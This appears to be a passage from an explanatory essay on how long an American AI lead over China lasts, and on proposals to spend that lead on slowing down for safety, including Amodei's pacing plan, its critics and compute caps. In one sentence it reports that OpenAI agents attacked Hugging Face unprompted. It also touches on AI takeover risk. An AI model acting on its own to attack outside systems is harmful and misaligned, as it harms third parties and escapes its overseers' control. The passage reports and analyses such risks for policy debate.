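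The strongest sign of a large m comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR calculated that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If research as a whole had sped up sevenfold, a four-month lag would leave the leader 24 months of progress ahead.

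But that seven isn't a reliable value for m, because it covers only one company and one measure, and the faster fall could come from more chips or a few good human ideas as well as from AI doing research. Progress in finished models has sped up much less. The leaders' pace on Raschka's index only about doubled between the summer and the autumn, and Moonshot sped up too.

An m between 1 and 2 therefore seems a reasonable guess for AI research as a whole in late 2026, which gives the leader at most about two months if rivals need four months to copy the advance. That could change quickly. Anthropic's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and under the formula, a rise from 80% to 90% would double m from 5 to 10.

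### Spending a lead on safety

A company with a lead can use it to slow down and make its models safer, rather than to get further ahead. In the simplest case, a company four months ahead could stop for four months and still be level with its rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the whole industry should slow down. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Most of the published figures don't support a claim that strong. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended. Developers could have done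 little with the extra time in 2023, but current models are capable enough to study.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then to coordination with governments such as China's. He said the plan would not cause the United States to lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He continued to reject a pause, and wrote that Anthropic had at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

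A year or two is much longer than the measured lead over China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that the planned slowdown would help China win the race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the plan doesn't go far enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

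Both criticisms compare the length of the slowdown with the present gap. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the gap would change if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, researchers and data, and what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. When American companies slow down, the second part slows down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argued in August that a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

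The copying formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the American leader slows to 0.53, the follower's own research speed.

| Follower's situation | Lead after one year | Follower's progress in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed 0.53, copying continues | About 1 month | About 9 months |
| Own speed 0.53, copying stops | 4 months | About 6 months |
| Own speed 0.9, copying continues | None: the follower overtakes within 10 months | More than 10 months |

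In the first row, the follower slows from 12 months of progress a year to about nine, but the leader still loses most of its lead. In the second, the United States has blocked distillation, theft and the rest, and its lead lasts the whole year. The third assumes that China makes 90% of its progress by itself, so the United States quickly loses its lead if it slows down. The argument therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and people already disagreed about that in the case of distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable, though Anthropic's efforts so far suggest that fixing it won't be easy.

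Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks America's real advantage is in chips. An American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and equally good models could match its research speed using about 29% of that compute, and spend the rest on safety, security and serving customers. But he warns that the American lead is illusory if China can steal or distil most of it overnight, and that laboratories aren't on track to secure themselves against a state. He also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs apart.

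How a slowdown is designed also affects the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest, as one option, letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. On public tests, the best open-weight models are less than nine months behind the frontier, so Chinese developers, who wouldn't be subject to the rule, might have better research tools than American developers. Limits on compute avoid this problem. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI ability by about a year. They think that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

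Protecting the lead could make an international agreement harder to reach. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, and expects that a secure American lead would give the best chance of working with China on safety. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. If he is right, the United States may be able to slow down alone for a year or so and keep its lead, but it would have to offer to give up some of that lead to get the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants.
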